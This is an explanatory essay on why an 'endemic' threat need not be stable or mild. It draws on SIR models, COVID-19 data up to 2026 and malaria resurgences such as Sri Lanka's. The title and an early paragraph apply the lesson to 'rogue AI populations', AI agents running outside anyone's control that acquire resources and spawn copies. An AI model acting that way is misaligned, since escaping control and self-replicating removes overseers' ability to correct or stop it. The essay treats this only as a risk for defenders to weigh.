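# Why an endemic threat is not necessarily stable or mild: the lesson of endemic disease for rogue AI populations

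## What "endemic" means and what an endemic equilibrium is

An endemic threat is not necessarily stable or mild. People often call a threat endemic when they cannot remove it, and many then assume that it will stay at a steady level and do little harm.

The word "endemic" comes from epidemiology, the study of how diseases spread and how to control them. An endemic disease persists in a population without being reintroduced from outside. The common cold is endemic in most of the world. Malaria is endemic in many tropical countries but not in Britain, where travellers bring home a few cases every year and the infection spreads no further. Smallpox was endemic until vaccination ended it. These diseases range from a nuisance to one of the worst killers in history, which suggests that calling a disease endemic reveals little about how severe it is.

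During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people took "endemic" to mean that the danger had passed, which Michaelis and Wass consider a misconception in *It does not matter whether COVID-19 is pandemic or endemic*. A similar expectation appears in the debate about rogue AI populations, meaning AI agents that run outside anyone's control and can obtain resources and start more agents. If removing every such agent would take too many resources, defenders might tolerate a small population and expect it to stay small. They would be assuming both that the population would stay steady and that its effects would stay mild, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

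### Definitions

*Principles of Epidemiology in Public Health Practice, Third Edition*, a training text from the CDC, the US public health agency, defines endemic as "the constant presence of an agent or health condition" in an area or population. It also uses the word for the usual prevalence of a condition. Prevalence is the number of existing cases at one moment, whereas incidence is the number of new cases over a period. The same glossary defines an epidemic as more cases than expected in a given place or group during a given period. Because the definition depends on the expected number, a few cases can be an epidemic in one place while a hundred thousand are normal in another.

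Severity appears in neither definition. CDC measures it separately, with the case-fatality rate: the proportion of people with a condition who die from it.

Public health workers usually describe their goals for a disease in terms from a 1997 workshop, which Dowdle summarised in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*. Control means deliberately reducing a disease to a "locally acceptable level", as with diarrhoeal diseases, and the effort has to continue or the reduction is lost. Elimination means reducing new cases to zero in one region. Dowdle distinguishes eliminating a disease (neonatal tetanus, whose bacterium remains in the environment) from eliminating the infection itself (measles or polio in some regions), but both require continued measures. Eradication is a permanent reduction to zero worldwide, as with smallpox, after which the measures can stop. Extinction goes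 further and means that the agent no longer exists even in a laboratory, but Dowdle had no example of this.

These terms are not fully settled. A group whose proposals CDC published wanted to replace "elimination" with "regional eradication". The important distinction here is between eradication and everything short of it, because only eradication lets people stop their control efforts. A disease under control stays at a tolerable level because people keep working to hold it there.

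"Endemic" itself has at least three meanings among specialists, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

In its loosest sense, "endemic" means that a disease is always present, even if its level changes. *Endemic means change as SARS-CoV-2 evolves* (Otto, MacPherson and Colijn, 2023) uses the word this way. It calls COVID-19 endemic because the disease is widespread and persistent, and adds that endemic means neither "constant" nor "rare".

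A stricter usage of "endemic" requires a steady state, the balance that a mathematical model settles into when its rates do not change. *Projecting the SARS-CoV-2 transition from pandemicity to endemicity* (Cohen, Spiro and Viboud, 2022) defines endemicity as persistence over several years "at a steady annual level of infection".

Other writers use "endemic" to mean that a disease is predictable as well as persistent. According to the 2025 review *A Comparison of Conserved Features in the Human Coronavirus Family*, endemic viruses persist and follow predictable patterns, as influenza does when it peaks each winter. But a predictable disease can still fluctuate widely. Before vaccination, measles in British cities mostly produced a large epidemic every second year.

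Some apparent disputes about whether a disease is endemic come from different meanings of the word. Otto and colleagues described COVID-19 as endemic in 2023. The 2025 review held that it had not yet reached the endemicity of the older human coronaviruses, because its waves remained unpredictable. The two hardly disagree about the virus. Similarly, "endemic but unstable" is a contradiction to a modeller who uses "endemic" to mean a steady state, but it describes many diseases if the word means constant presence. People make an error when they switch meanings partway through an argument, calling a threat endemic because it has persisted and then concluding that it must be steady because endemic things are steady. A similar switch can lead them to conclude that a threat is mild, since *As Omicron Takes Hold and Other New Variants Arise* proposed low hospitalisation and death rates as a criterion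 for endemic COVID-19, which would make an endemic disease mild by definition.

From here on, "endemic" means constantly present. The steady state has its own name, the endemic equilibrium.

### The simplest endemic equilibrium

An endemic equilibrium is the level of infection at which new cases exactly replace those that end. This level depends heavily on the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of new infections that one case causes when everyone is susceptible. An infection dies out if R0 is below 1, because each case causes fewer than one new case on average, and spreads if R0 is above 1 until it runs short of people to infect.

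Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*, warn against the common mistakes of treating R0 as a biological constant of a pathogen or as a measure of severity. Its value depends on how people behave and on their surroundings as well as on the pathogen.

Take a population of constant size. Newborns are susceptible, each person catches the infection at most once, and those who recover stay immune until they die. Births and deaths both run at a rate m per head per year. Epidemiologists call this an SIR model, after its three groups: susceptible, infectious and removed, where "removed" here means immune. Write s for the susceptible share of the population and i for the infectious share. Then:

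change in s = m − βsi − ms

change in i = βsi − (γ + m)i

Here β is the transmission rate and γ is the recovery rate. Each year, births add m to the susceptible share, while infection removes βsi and deaths from other causes remove ms. The infectious share grows by the same βsi and shrinks as people recover or die. An infectious person stays infectious for 1/(γ + m) years on average and would infect β people a year if everyone were susceptible, so R0 = β/(γ + m).

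At equilibrium both changes are zero. The equation for i then gives s = (γ + m)/β, which is 1/R0. There is a simple reason for this. A case that would infect R0 people in a fully susceptible population infects only R0 × s when a share s is susceptible, and the level of infection can hold only where that product equals one. With s known, the equation for s says that new infections, βsi, must equal m − ms. So:

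yearly infections per head = m(1 − 1/R0)

If R0 is 5, people live 70 years on average, and an infection lasts 10 days, then one fifth of the population is susceptible at equilibrium. Each year, 1/70 × 4/5 of the population, or about 1.14%, becomes infected. In a population of 10 million, that is roughly 114,000 infections a year, with about 3,100 people infectious at any moment.

Nobody catches the infection twice, so yearly infections at equilibrium cannot exceed yearly births, however contagious the disease. Births add susceptible people at a slow and fairly constant rate. In the formula, tripling R0 from 5 to 15 raises yearly infections only from 1.14% to 1.33% of the population. A single epidemic year can exceed the limit, but only by infecting susceptible people who have accumulated over earlier years.

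The formula does not include the share of infected people who die. The 114,000 yearly infections cause about 11 deaths if the disease kills 0.01% of those who catch it, and about 5,700 if it kills 5%. The equilibrium and its stability are the same in both cases.

That comparison does rest on a condition. People must stop being infectious after the same ten days on average whether they recover or die. A disease that killed its victims sooner would have less time to spread, and its R0 would fall. Greer, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence of oscillations in a simple epidemic model with demographic data*, write the model in a form that makes the condition explicit, with one overall rate at which people leave the infectious group and a fixed fraction of them leaving by death. Their equations give yearly infections equal to births × (1 − 1/R0), whatever that fraction is. (The deadlier disease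 would leave the population about 4% smaller in the long run, at 9.6 million, but with births unchanged the number of infections would be the same.)

Greer and colleagues built their version of the model for smallpox, which killed about 30% of the people it infected. They put its R0 between 3 and 7, and in their model the endemic equilibrium is stable whenever R0 exceeds 1. At a 30% fatality rate, the population in the worked example would lose about 34,000 people a year at equilibrium. So even a proof that a threat would settle at a stable level would not show how much harm it would do.

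### When immunity wanes

Lasting immunity is a strong assumption that does not hold for many respiratory infections. Suppose instead that immunity lasts a year on average and everything else stays the same.

One fifth of the population is still susceptible at equilibrium, because the balance condition does not change. The average person therefore spends four fifths of the time either infected or immune. Ten days of infection plus a year of immunity last about 1.03 years, and dividing 0.8 by 1.03 gives about 0.78 infections per person per year. Otto and colleagues derive the same expression by solving a model without births and deaths, and including them raises the figure only to 0.79.

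| Population of 10 million, R0 = 5, ten-day infection | Lasting immunity | Immunity lasting a year on average |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible at any moment | 2 million | 2 million |
| Infectious at any moment | 3,100 | 213,000 |
| New infections a year | 114,000 | 7.8 million |
| Deaths a year at 0.01% fatality | 11 | 780 |

Infections rise almost seventyfold. The pathogen is no more contagious than before and no more dangerous to each person it infects, but it kills about 780 people a year instead of 11. People use "mild" to mean both a low fatality rate per infection and a low death toll, but these are also different things.

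The 780 is probably too high for a real infection of this kind, because it is based on the assumption that every reinfection is as dangerous as the first infection. Cohen and colleagues judge that for SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, immunity against infection fades quickly while protection against severe disease lasts longer. Where that holds, deaths rise less than infections.

### What "stable" means

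An equilibrium is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance. Suppose that a run of crowded festivals gives the example population a burst of extra infections. The resulting immunity leaves fewer than one fifth of people susceptible, so each case causes less than one new case on average and infections fall. In a quiet season, susceptible people accumulate until each case causes more than one new case on average, and infections climb back. This correction happens without anyone intervening, and it is the best argument for the intuition that endemic diseases settle down.

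But infections return to the equilibrium only while R0, the birth rate and the duration of immunity stay fixed. If one of those values changes, the equilibrium itself moves, and the same self-correction then brings infections to the new level and keeps them there.

How far the level moves depends on which rate changes. In the waning example, raising R0 from 5 to 6 increases yearly infections only slightly, from 0.78 to 0.81 per head. Cutting the average duration of immunity from a year to six months instead nearly doubles them, to about 1.5 per head.

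Otto and colleagues worked this out for new variants of a virus. A variant that can reinfect people sooner after each infection raises the endemic level roughly in proportion to the faster loss of immunity. A variant that evades immunity only once, because people then build immunity specific to it, causes a wave but does not change the long-run level. More transmissible variants fall in between, and their effect is larger when R0 is low. At an R0 of about 2, which Otto and colleagues take as typical for COVID-19 in a population that has already been exposed to the virus, a 20% rise in transmission would add about 17% to infections, compared with 4% in the example with R0 = 5. Two variants that spread equally fast at first can lead to very different endemic levels, so the size of the initial wave is a poor guide to the new equilibrium.

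People can also change the level. In the model of Otto and colleagues, vaccination moves susceptible people directly into the immune group. If health workers in the example vaccinated 10% of the population each year, always choosing people whose immunity had worn off, and the vaccine protected as well as an infection does, yearly infections would fall from 0.78 to 0.68 per person. If they stopped, infections would climb back to 0.78. The equilibrium at 0.68 is stable only while the campaign continues, which makes it an example of what Dowdle calls control.

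An endemic equilibrium is also not guaranteed to be stable. It was stable in all the cases that Otto and colleagues examined, but they point out that it can become unstable when a model divides the loss of immunity into many successive stages. This makes immunity last nearly the same time for everyone, so people infected in the same wave become susceptible again at about the same time and can be infected together in the next one. The infection then persists without settling at a steady level.

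### Waves around the equilibrium

Even in the simplest model, which has a stable equilibrium, infections approach that equilibrium in waves. An epidemic uses up susceptible people faster than births replace them, and infections then fall well below the equilibrium. Births slowly refill the susceptible group past the one-fifth mark while infections are still low, so the next epidemic overshoots again, by a little less.

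Greer and colleagues give a formula for the time between peaks. For R0 = 5, a 70-year life and a ten-day infection, it gives about 4.4 years, and the waves take about 28 years to shrink to a little over a third of their original size. A level that takes decades to reach is of little practical use to a human institution. Infections settle much faster when immunity wanes. In the example with one-year immunity, the waves come about every six months and shrink by the same factor in about five months. *Modelling immunity gaps to quantify infection resurgences* found the same contrast in a more detailed model. Infections quickly reached a high long-run level when immunity was short-lived, but oscillated for much longer before settling at a low level when immunity lasted longer.

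In real populations, something usually keeps disturbing the approach to equilibrium. When Greer and colleagues replaced the constant birth and death rates in their smallpox model with historical figures, the waves no longer died away, although nothing in the model forced them to recur. Records of smallpox deaths show dominant cycles of 6.6 years in the Hida district of Japan, 5.5 years in British India and 5.2 years in Sweden. The model can reproduce these cycles, but this is weaker evidence for the model than it may seem, because Greer and colleagues chose the medically plausible combinations of R0 and infectious period that fitted the cycles best.

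Seasons are another source of disturbance. *The determinant of periodicity in Mycoplasma pneumoniae incidence*, a modelling study of a bacterial lung infection, confirms that oscillations die out in the basic model when the transmission rate is constant. But transmission among children rises in school terms and falls in the holidays. This regular variation, called seasonal forcing, can keep the waves going indefinitely and can also make them irregular. *First Principles Modeling of Nonlinear Incidence Rates in Seasonal Epidemics* recounts how earlier modellers used a seasonal version of the model to explain why measles switched between regular cycles and irregular, possibly chaotic epidemics.

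Measles before vaccination is the standard case, because the records are long and infection leaves lasting immunity. *Long-term dynamics of measles in London* fitted a model with seasons and changing births to weekly reports from 1897 to 1991. Two-year cycles prevailed in 65% of the weeks. Epidemics switched from yearly to every two years in 1920, back to yearly in the early 1940s, and back to every two years in 1950 with the post-war baby boom. Both world wars had changed the number of births, and many children had left London during the second. Most of the American cities in *Persistent Chaos of Measles Epidemics in the Prevaccination United States* had larger and less frequent epidemics than British cities, which the study attributes to a small difference in the seasonal pattern of transmission, including a longer summer lull.

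## COVID-19: how "endemic" came to be taken for "mild"

In January 2022 the Omicron variant of SARS-CoV-2 was infecting record numbers of Europeans, but a smaller share of them went to hospital or died than in earlier waves. Politicians began to call COVID-19 endemic, or nearly so. On 9 January the British education secretary, Nadhim Zahawi, told the BBC that the country was "on a path towards transitioning from pandemic to endemic" (The Japan Times, 2022). The next day the Spanish prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, asked the European Union to debate treating COVID-19 as an endemic illness like influenza. He was the first leader of a major European country to do so, according to *Spain suggests a radical ‘end-demic’ approach to Omicron* (Mount, 2022). *Too soon to treat COVID-19 like flu, say experts* (Reuters Health, 2022) explained that health services would then stop recording every case and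 stop testing everyone with symptoms.

Sánchez had a fair point about severity, since deaths had fallen dramatically as a proportion of recorded cases. But a falling death rate doesn't show that infections have stabilized, and they plainly had not. One forecast at the time had Omicron infecting more than half of Europe within two months. VOA News' *Spain PM Urges Europe to Treat COVID as More 'Endemic' Illness* (2022) explained the term as "a regularly occurring milder disease like the flu", which includes both steadiness and mildness in the definition. People could then reason in a circle, calling COVID-19 endemic because Omicron was milder and expecting it to stay mild because it was endemic.

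The World Health Organization (WHO) objected within days. On 18 January, Mike Ryan, who ran its emergencies programme, pointed out that endemic malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people. "Endemic in itself does not mean good," he said, as OPB's *COVID-19 health emergency could be over this year, WHO says* (2022) reported. Ryan agreed that the virus would probably never disappear. He wanted governments to reduce disease to low levels by vaccinating as many people as possible, which he thought could end the emergency.

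Many governments were already dropping mask mandates and cutting their COVID-19 budgets as Omicron ebbed. *Endemic is not the end*, by the global health organisation PATH, complained that many high-income countries took endemicity to mean the end of the problem. The word "endemic" probably did not decide any of these policies by itself, since restrictions were burdensome and Omicron spread despite them, but it made the decisions seem more scientific.

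*Epidemiological contemplation for a currently pragmatic COVID-19 health passport* recounts a January 2021 survey by the journal *Nature* of more than 100 immunologists, virologists and infectious disease researchers. Many expected the virus to become endemic and to pose less danger over time, so politicians did not invent the link between "endemic" and "mild". The researchers had reasons for their forecast, but it was about one virus, and people went wrong when they treated it as part of what "endemic" means.

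### Katzourakis's objection

The best-known reply was *COVID-19: endemic doesn't mean harmless*, a column by Aris Katzourakis, who studies the evolution of viruses at Oxford. It appeared in *Nature* on 24 January 2022. According to a summary in Becker's Hospital Review, Katzourakis argued that people were misusing the word "endemic" and that this made them complacent about how many people COVID-19 might still kill.

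Katzourakis began with the strict definition of an endemic infection, which is one whose overall rates are static. The common cold fits that definition, but so do Lassa fever, malaria and polio, and so did smallpox. Malaria killed more than 600,000 people in 2020, and tuberculosis killed 1.5 million.

A forecast of endemicity therefore leaves out most of what a health minister needs to know, including when infections will settle, how much illness and death they will cause, and who will remain susceptible. Katzourakis thought that policy and behaviour would determine these things, so he called the assumption of mildness dangerous as well as wrong. A government that expects a mild outcome whatever it does has an excuse to do little. The virus then spreads freely, and every additional infection is another chance for a worse variant to arise.

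He also rejected the idea that viruses naturally become milder. Alpha and Delta, two earlier variants, were more virulent than the original strain, and the second wave of the 1918 influenza pandemic was far deadlier than the first.

He therefore recommended that governments drop what he called "lazy optimism", be realistic about the death and disability to expect, and set targets for reducing them with new variants in mind. He also wanted them to use vaccines, antiviral drugs, tests, masks and better ventilation worldwide, share vaccines fairly, and fund new ones that protect against a wider range of variants.

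Most of Katzourakis's argument holds up well, but he used "endemic" a little loosely himself. He defined endemic infections as static, then said they can cause disruptive waves, which is true only if "endemic" has the broader sense of constantly present. His example, the 2019 measles outbreak in the United States, was also a poor one, because the country had eliminated measles in 2000 and the outbreak started with imported cases. The London measles records are better evidence that an endemic disease can cause such waves.

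### Whether Omicron's mildness was luck

In March 2022, Markov, Katzourakis and Stilianakis described Omicron's lower severity as a "lucky coincidence" in *Antigenic evolution will lead to new SARS-CoV-2 variants with unpredictable severity*.

They argue that which variants spread best depends on how many people are immune. When nobody is immune, a virus gains most by becoming more infectious, and Alpha and then Delta were each about 50% more infectious than the variant before. Once most people have some immunity, that immunity becomes the main obstacle, so extra infectiousness helps much less and variants that can reinfect people have the advantage. Severity has little effect on which variants spread in either case, since COVID-19 usually turns severe after a patient has already passed the virus on.

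On this view, the severity of each new variant is close to random, and most earlier variants had turned out badly. Omicron was the first major variant to be less virulent than the strains around it. Markov and colleagues also noticed that no dominant variant had descended from the previous one. The next might therefore come from a different branch and lack whatever made Omicron milder, such as its tendency to infect the upper airways rather than the lungs.

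Markov and colleagues predicted that immune escape would continue and probably speed up as immunity grew, and they expected new variants to come from outside the dominant lineage. Anyone can check both predictions. Markov and colleagues also warned that a future variant could combine immune escape with high virulence. A few years without such a variant can make this look less likely but cannot refute it, because the warning is only about what is possible.

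### The case that COVID-19 would become mild

The best argument that endemic COVID-19 could be mild was a year older and did not rely on Omicron. *Immunological characteristics govern the transition of COVID-19 to endemicity* (Lavine, Bjornstad and Antia, 2021) showed how the disease could become mild without any change in the virus.

Lavine and colleagues started from four other human coronaviruses, which circulate everywhere and mostly cause colds. In an old experiment, volunteers could catch one of these viruses again within a year, but their symptoms were mild and they cleared the virus sooner. Lavine and colleagues concluded that the effects of immunity fade at different speeds. Protection against infection fades quickly, while protection against serious illness lasts much longer. Reinfected people are also somewhat less infectious than people infected for the first time.

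Blood samples supported this. Children first catch these coronaviruses at an average age of between 3.4 and 5.1 years, earlier than they caught measles before vaccination, and almost everyone has had them by 15. Infection this early requires more circulating virus than first infections alone could plausibly supply, so reinfected older people must be passing it on. Yet nobody over 15 in the samples had detectable levels of the antibodies that mark a first infection.

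Now suppose that immunity to SARS-CoV-2 works in the same way. When the virus first arrives, nobody has had it, so people of all ages have first infections, which are far more dangerous to a 70-year-old than to a toddler. Some years later, almost everyone has had it, and the only first infections are in young children, who rarely die of it. Adults still catch it repeatedly, but they have lasting protection against severe disease. The infection fatality ratio, the share of infected people who die, falls steeply as first infections move into childhood. In the model it eventually drops below 0.1%, roughly the figure Lavine and colleagues used for seasonal influenza.

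Lavine and colleagues estimated that the transition would take anywhere from a few years to a few decades. It is faster when the virus spreads easily and when immunity against infection is short-lived, because people are then exposed sooner. A fast transition also means many early deaths, so they favoured social distancing until a vaccine was ready. A vaccine that protected people as infection does could bring on the mild phase sooner.

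In the worked example from the previous section, the number of deaths depends heavily on how dangerous reinfections are. With immunity lasting a year, a population of 10 million has about 7.8 million infections a year but only about 143,000 births, so fewer than 2% of infections can be first infections. If every infection carries a 0.01% risk of death, about 780 people die each year, but if only first infections carry that risk, about 14 do. Lavine and colleagues treated deaths from reinfection as negligible in their main calculation. They relaxed this assumption in further runs and still got mild disease in the long run, but that result depended on SARS-CoV-2 immunity resembling immunity to the cold viruses, which nobody could confirm in January 2021.

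Lavine and colleagues also ran the same calculation for a virus like the one that causes MERS, a rarer and deadlier coronavirus disease that is severe in young children as well as in the old. The overall fatality ratio of this virus did not fall at all as it became endemic. In the model, both viruses become endemic, but only the COVID-19 virus becomes mild. Whether an endemic virus becomes mild depends on how first infections affect children and how well those infections protect against later illness.

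### Severity and deaths up to 2026

COVID-19 has become much less deadly. American death certificates listed it as an underlying or contributing cause of about 460,000 deaths in 2021, 245,000 in 2022 and 76,000 in 2023. *Respiratory Virus Activity* reports 34,981 deaths from July 2024 to June 2025, which it treats as a minimum because not everyone who dies of COVID-19 is tested. Its modelled estimate for October 2024 to early July 2025 is 34,000 to 53,000 deaths and 290,000 to 450,000 hospital admissions. The following winter was lighter, with weekly admissions peaking at 2.0 per 100,000 people in January 2026, compared with 4.2 a year earlier, according to CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*.

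Those totals also reflect how many people caught the virus. *Trends in Coronavirus Disease 2019 Mortality Within a US Academic Health System* (Turner, Stout and Jenks, 2026) comes closer to measuring the risk to each infected person, because it follows adults who tested positive in the Duke University health system. The share who died within 30 days fell from 2.2% in 2020 to 0.8% by 2022, and has stayed between 0.8% and 1.0% since. Adjusted for age and other illnesses, the odds of death were about 82% lower in 2025 than in 2020, but nearly all of that improvement had happened by 2023. Changes in who gets tested could distort these figures in either direction.

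Comparisons with influenza show a similar narrowing. In 2020, COVID-19 patients in hospital were five times as likely to die as influenza patients had been in earlier seasons, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Yes, COVID Is Still Deadlier Than the Flu* (2023) and HealthDay's *Mortality Higher for COVID-19 Hospitalization Than for Flu in 2023/2024 Season* report comparisons from later winters by a research group at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The newest comparison, *Dynamics of Hospitalization and Outcomes of Patients with COVID-19* (Maor, Amir and colleagues, 2026), covers about 2,000 adults with one disease or the other in an Israeli hospital.

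| Hospital patients | Period | COVID-19 patients who died within 30 days | Influenza patients who died within 30 days | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US veterans | Winter 2022–23 | 5.97% | 3.75% | 61% higher risk with COVID-19 |
| US veterans | Winter 2023–24 | 5.70% | 4.24% | 35% higher risk with COVID-19 |
| Adults at one Israeli hospital | September 2023 to August 2025 | 17.3% | 10.7% | 13% higher odds with COVID-19, compatible with no difference |

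The raw gap in the Israeli hospital is large mainly because its COVID-19 patients were ten years older on average. But COVID-19 may still be the more dangerous of the two diseases for a hospital patient. The Israeli estimate has an uncertainty range from 14% lower odds to 49% higher, and when Maor and colleagues also adjusted for the year of admission, COVID-19 patients had clearly higher odds of dying within 90 days. In Poland, *Comparison of the Clinical Course of Viral Respiratory Infections in Hospitalized Patients* found higher mortality with COVID-19 than with influenza as recently as the 2025–26 season. Vaccination may explain some of the disagreement. Among US veterans, MIMS's *COVID-19 outcomes more severe than those of flu, RSV* reports excess deaths from COVID-19 only in people who had not had a recent vaccine.

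Lavine and colleagues got the direction right, and the timing fits the fast end of their range. They also seem to have been right about the main cause. According to ContagionLive (2026), a CDC-led team that estimated the US burden of COVID-19 up to September 2024 thinks population immunity was probably the largest factor in the decline. But vaccines supplied much of that immunity, treatment improved, and Omicron itself was less virulent. Nobody can cleanly separate these influences, because they all arrived within about two years.

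It is less clear whether COVID-19 is now as mild as it becomes in the model. In the American estimates for 2024–25, deaths were about 0.3% of symptomatic illnesses. The share of all infections that were fatal must be lower, since some infections cause no symptoms, but nobody knows by how much. People aged 65 or over accounted for 88% of the recorded deaths. Most people that age have some immunity by now, so reinfections in old age can evidently still be harmful.

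This does not refute the model, which predicts mild disease only once old people have first been exposed to the virus as children. Today's old people were first exposed to it, or to a vaccine, late in life. The first people to catch COVID-19 in childhood will not reach 75 until around the 2080s, so the full prediction can't be tested before then. The evidence from children is mixed but mostly favourable. In 2024–25, babies under six months went to hospital with COVID-19 slightly more often than people aged 65 to 74, which does not fit what Lavine and colleagues meant by "mild childhood sniffles". Deaths were rare, though, with 187 recorded among under-18s.

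### Waves and variants up to 2026

COVID-19 has risen and fallen repeatedly. Influenza peaks once a year in the United States, but COVID-19 has usually peaked twice, in summer and in winter. The share of positive American tests peaked at 17.9% in August 2024, fell to 4.0% in November, and rose again to 6.7% in early January 2025. At the Israeli hospital, admissions peaked every five or six months.

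Unlike the waves in the simple model with one-year immunity, these have not faded, probably because seasons and new variants keep disturbing the balance.

Omicron displaced Delta around the start of 2022. The XBB lineage took over in early 2023, and JN.1 around January 2024. Both belong to the Omicron family, but neither descended from the lineage that dominated just before it, much as Markov and colleagues had expected. Neither was as severe as Delta. Among hospitalized veterans, the risk of death did not change significantly when JN.1 arrived, according to U.S. Medicine's *Veterans Study Suggested Current JN.1 Strain Not Less Severe*. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is weak evidence about the virus itself, because the population had far more immunity when JN.1 arrived than when Delta did.

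The replacement of old variants by new ones then slowed. From July 2024 to June 2025, every common lineage in the United States descended from JN.1, and it was the first season since the pandemic began in which no new strain took over. The CDC judges that variants with strong immune escape have been emerging less often in recent years, contrary to what Markov and colleagues had expected.

A possible exception is BA.3.2, an Omicron lineage only distantly related to JN.1, with 70 to 75 changes in its spike protein. It made up about 30% of sequenced cases in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands in the winter of 2025–26 (Fox News, *New COVID variant spreads across US as CDC raises concerns*). British health officials saw no sign that it caused worse disease, and it had not become dominant in the United States by May 2026. In September 2026 the most common lineage in Ontario, PJ.2.1, made up only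 13% of sequenced cases (Public Health Ontario, *SARS-CoV-2 Genomic Surveillance in Ontario*, 2026).

The most accurate forecast about variants has been a less dramatic one. In 2022 Cohen and colleagues expected the virus to change gradually, as influenza does, with a very different strain appearing now and then. They also expected some variants to arise when two strains exchanged genetic material. XBB came from such an exchange, JN.1's ancestor was one of the very different strains, and the JN.1 family has changed gradually since.

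The risk of death for an infected person fell sharply and then levelled off, while the number of infections has kept rising and falling. ASCP's *Severe COVID-19 Outcomes Among US Veterans Declined From 2023 To 2024* (2025) reports 196 hospital admissions per 10,000 veterans who tested positive in the JN.1 period and 193 in the period after it. If that pattern and the one at Duke are typical, American deaths roughly halved between 2023 and 2024–25 mostly because fewer people caught the virus, and a run of larger waves could raise deaths again even if severity stayed the same.

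CDC's forecasts show how hard it is to predict the size of a wave. In August 2025, its experts expected the coming winter's peak in COVID-19 hospital admissions to be about as high as the last one, or higher. In December, weeks before the peak, they still expected it to be similar. The peak came within about a week of the date in their model, but it was less than half as high as the previous winter's.

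CDC offers several explanations. A large wave in late summer may have left fewer people susceptible, which is the self-correction that makes an equilibrium stable. The lack of a new escape variant, milder variants or broader immunity would have lowered the equilibrium level for a while. Or hospitals may have tested and reported less. These explanations have different implications for the next winter, and we can't distinguish between them from the admission figures alone. By September 2026 infections were rising again in both countries. Ontario's count of positive specimens rose from 150 in the four weeks to late June to 518 in the four weeks to 19 September.

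## Malaria: a constant presence that kills, and returns when control weakens

Ryan and Katzourakis both cited malaria when they objected to treating "endemic" as good news. Malaria comes from a parasite that mosquitoes carry from person to person. It is a better test of the word than COVID-19 because health workers have reduced malaria in one country after another since the 1940s, and in many of those countries they later stopped their control work.

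WHO's *World malaria report 2025* (2025) estimates 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024. WHO's African region had 94% of the cases and 95% of the deaths. Three quarters of the people who died there, more than 430,000, were children under five.

In 2015 there were 230 million cases and 578,000 deaths. Most of the increase since then reflects population growth. Between 2015 and 2024, cases per 1,000 people at risk rose from 59 to 64, while deaths per 100,000 fell from 14.9 to 13.8. Worldwide, malaria rates have recently changed only a little from year to year, much as people expect of an endemic disease, but the disease has still killed about 600,000 people annually.

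Only about one case in 460 is fatal, so the death toll is high mainly because there are so many cases.

### Why constant transmission can look calm

Where mosquitoes repeatedly infect people with malaria, most adults have few symptoms because past infections have given them clinical immunity. This immunity makes a new infection less likely to cause symptoms but does not prevent it. Small children have not had time to develop immunity, so they suffer most of the severe disease. *A sticky situation* (Smith, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) suggests that people in such places may come to see malaria as "normal", since infections are frequent and death is a rare but expected result.

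Malaria can infect the same share of people from one year to the next, and make few adults seriously ill, while still killing children at a constant rate.

Heavy malaria transmission moves first infections into early childhood, as Lavine and colleagues predicted would happen with COVID-19, but early childhood is when malaria is most dangerous.

Clinical immunity also helps malaria persist. Infected people who feel well do not go to a clinic, and an untreated infection can pass to mosquitoes on and off for perhaps six to eight months. The adults who seem unaffected are therefore a large part of the reservoir from which children catch the disease.

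### A low level that depends on control

With malaria, the control programme is often the disturbance that pushes infections away from a stable equilibrium. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2012) explain in *Malaria resurgence* that insecticides and drugs reduce transmission while people keep using them, but usually don't change the underlying R0, which depends on the local mosquitoes, the environment and how people live. When control stops, infections climb back towards the level that R0 sets. Cohen and colleagues quote the malaria specialist Nájera, who called a resurgence "the return to a state of equilibrium which has been disturbed".

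Malaria's stability is bad news because the level of infection it returns to is high. In the 1970s, a trial of spraying and preventive drugs at Garki in northern Nigeria cut the share of people infected from about half to less than 5%. After the trial ended, the share quickly went back to about half.

Control efforts also hold down today's global toll. WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025) estimates that prevention and treatment helped to avert 170 million cases and a million deaths in 2024. Better housing and the growth of cities also contributed, so the figure does not show what would happen if every programme closed. But it suggests that malaria would kill far more people without continued control.

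### Sri Lanka

Sri Lanka had 2.8 million malaria cases in 1946. Health workers then sprayed insecticide inside houses across the country, and in 1963 they recorded 17 cases, 11 of which came from abroad.

The global eradication programme advised countries to stop spraying once transmission seemed to have ended, and to rely on finding and treating the remaining cases. Sri Lanka stopped spraying in 1964, but its surveillance had weakened and people were moving around the country for mining and farm work. Recorded cases rose from 150 in 1964 to 538,000 in 1969, multiplying about fivefold each year on average.

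In 1963 or 1964, the case count alone would have given an official little reason to worry. A country where malaria can no longer spread and one where spraying is barely holding it back can both report a few dozen cases a year, and an official cannot use the count to tell them apart until control stops.

The 538,000 cases in Sri Lanka's epidemic were only about a fifth of the 1946 figure. A second resurgence ran from 1982 to 1987, and researchers attributed it partly to the movement of soldiers and refugees during a war. According to The Week's *Huge strides are being made in the fight against malaria*, Sri Lanka reported no locally acquired cases for the first time in 2013, fifty years after the count had fallen to six. WHO has since certified the country malaria-free, which requires at least three consecutive years without local transmission.

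### How often weakened control was to blame

Malaria has resurged in many countries besides Sri Lanka. Cohen and colleagues found reports of 75 resurgences in 61 countries between the 1930s and the 2000s. In August 2011 they searched medical databases and WHO's records for articles on malaria that used words such as "resurgence" or "re-emergence", then followed up the references. They counted an event only if control measures had first suppressed malaria and it had then risen for more than one year or season. This narrowed 927 records to the 208 reports that described the 75 resurgences.

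For 68 of the 75 resurgences (91%), at least one report put some of the blame on a weakened control programme. More than half of those 68 involved a shortage of money or other resources. Reports blamed a rise in the underlying potential for transmission in 44 cases, often because infected people or mosquitoes had moved into the area. They blamed resistance to drugs or insecticides in only 24. (Many resurgences had several suggested causes, so the numbers overlap.)

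Three of the resurgences show the pattern:

| Place | Before control | Lowest level | What changed | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | About 100 million cases a year in the early 20th century | About 100,000 cases in 1965 | The US stopped supplying the insecticide DDT, and India could not replace all of it | 6 million cases in 1976 |
| Zanzibar | 76% of people infected in 1957 | Under 5% in 1967 | The government suspended spraying | 54% infected on the main island in 1973 |
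| Western Kenyan highlands | Not given | 0.5–2% infected | Local government took over the cost in 1957 and could not afford it | A "striking increase" by 1959 |

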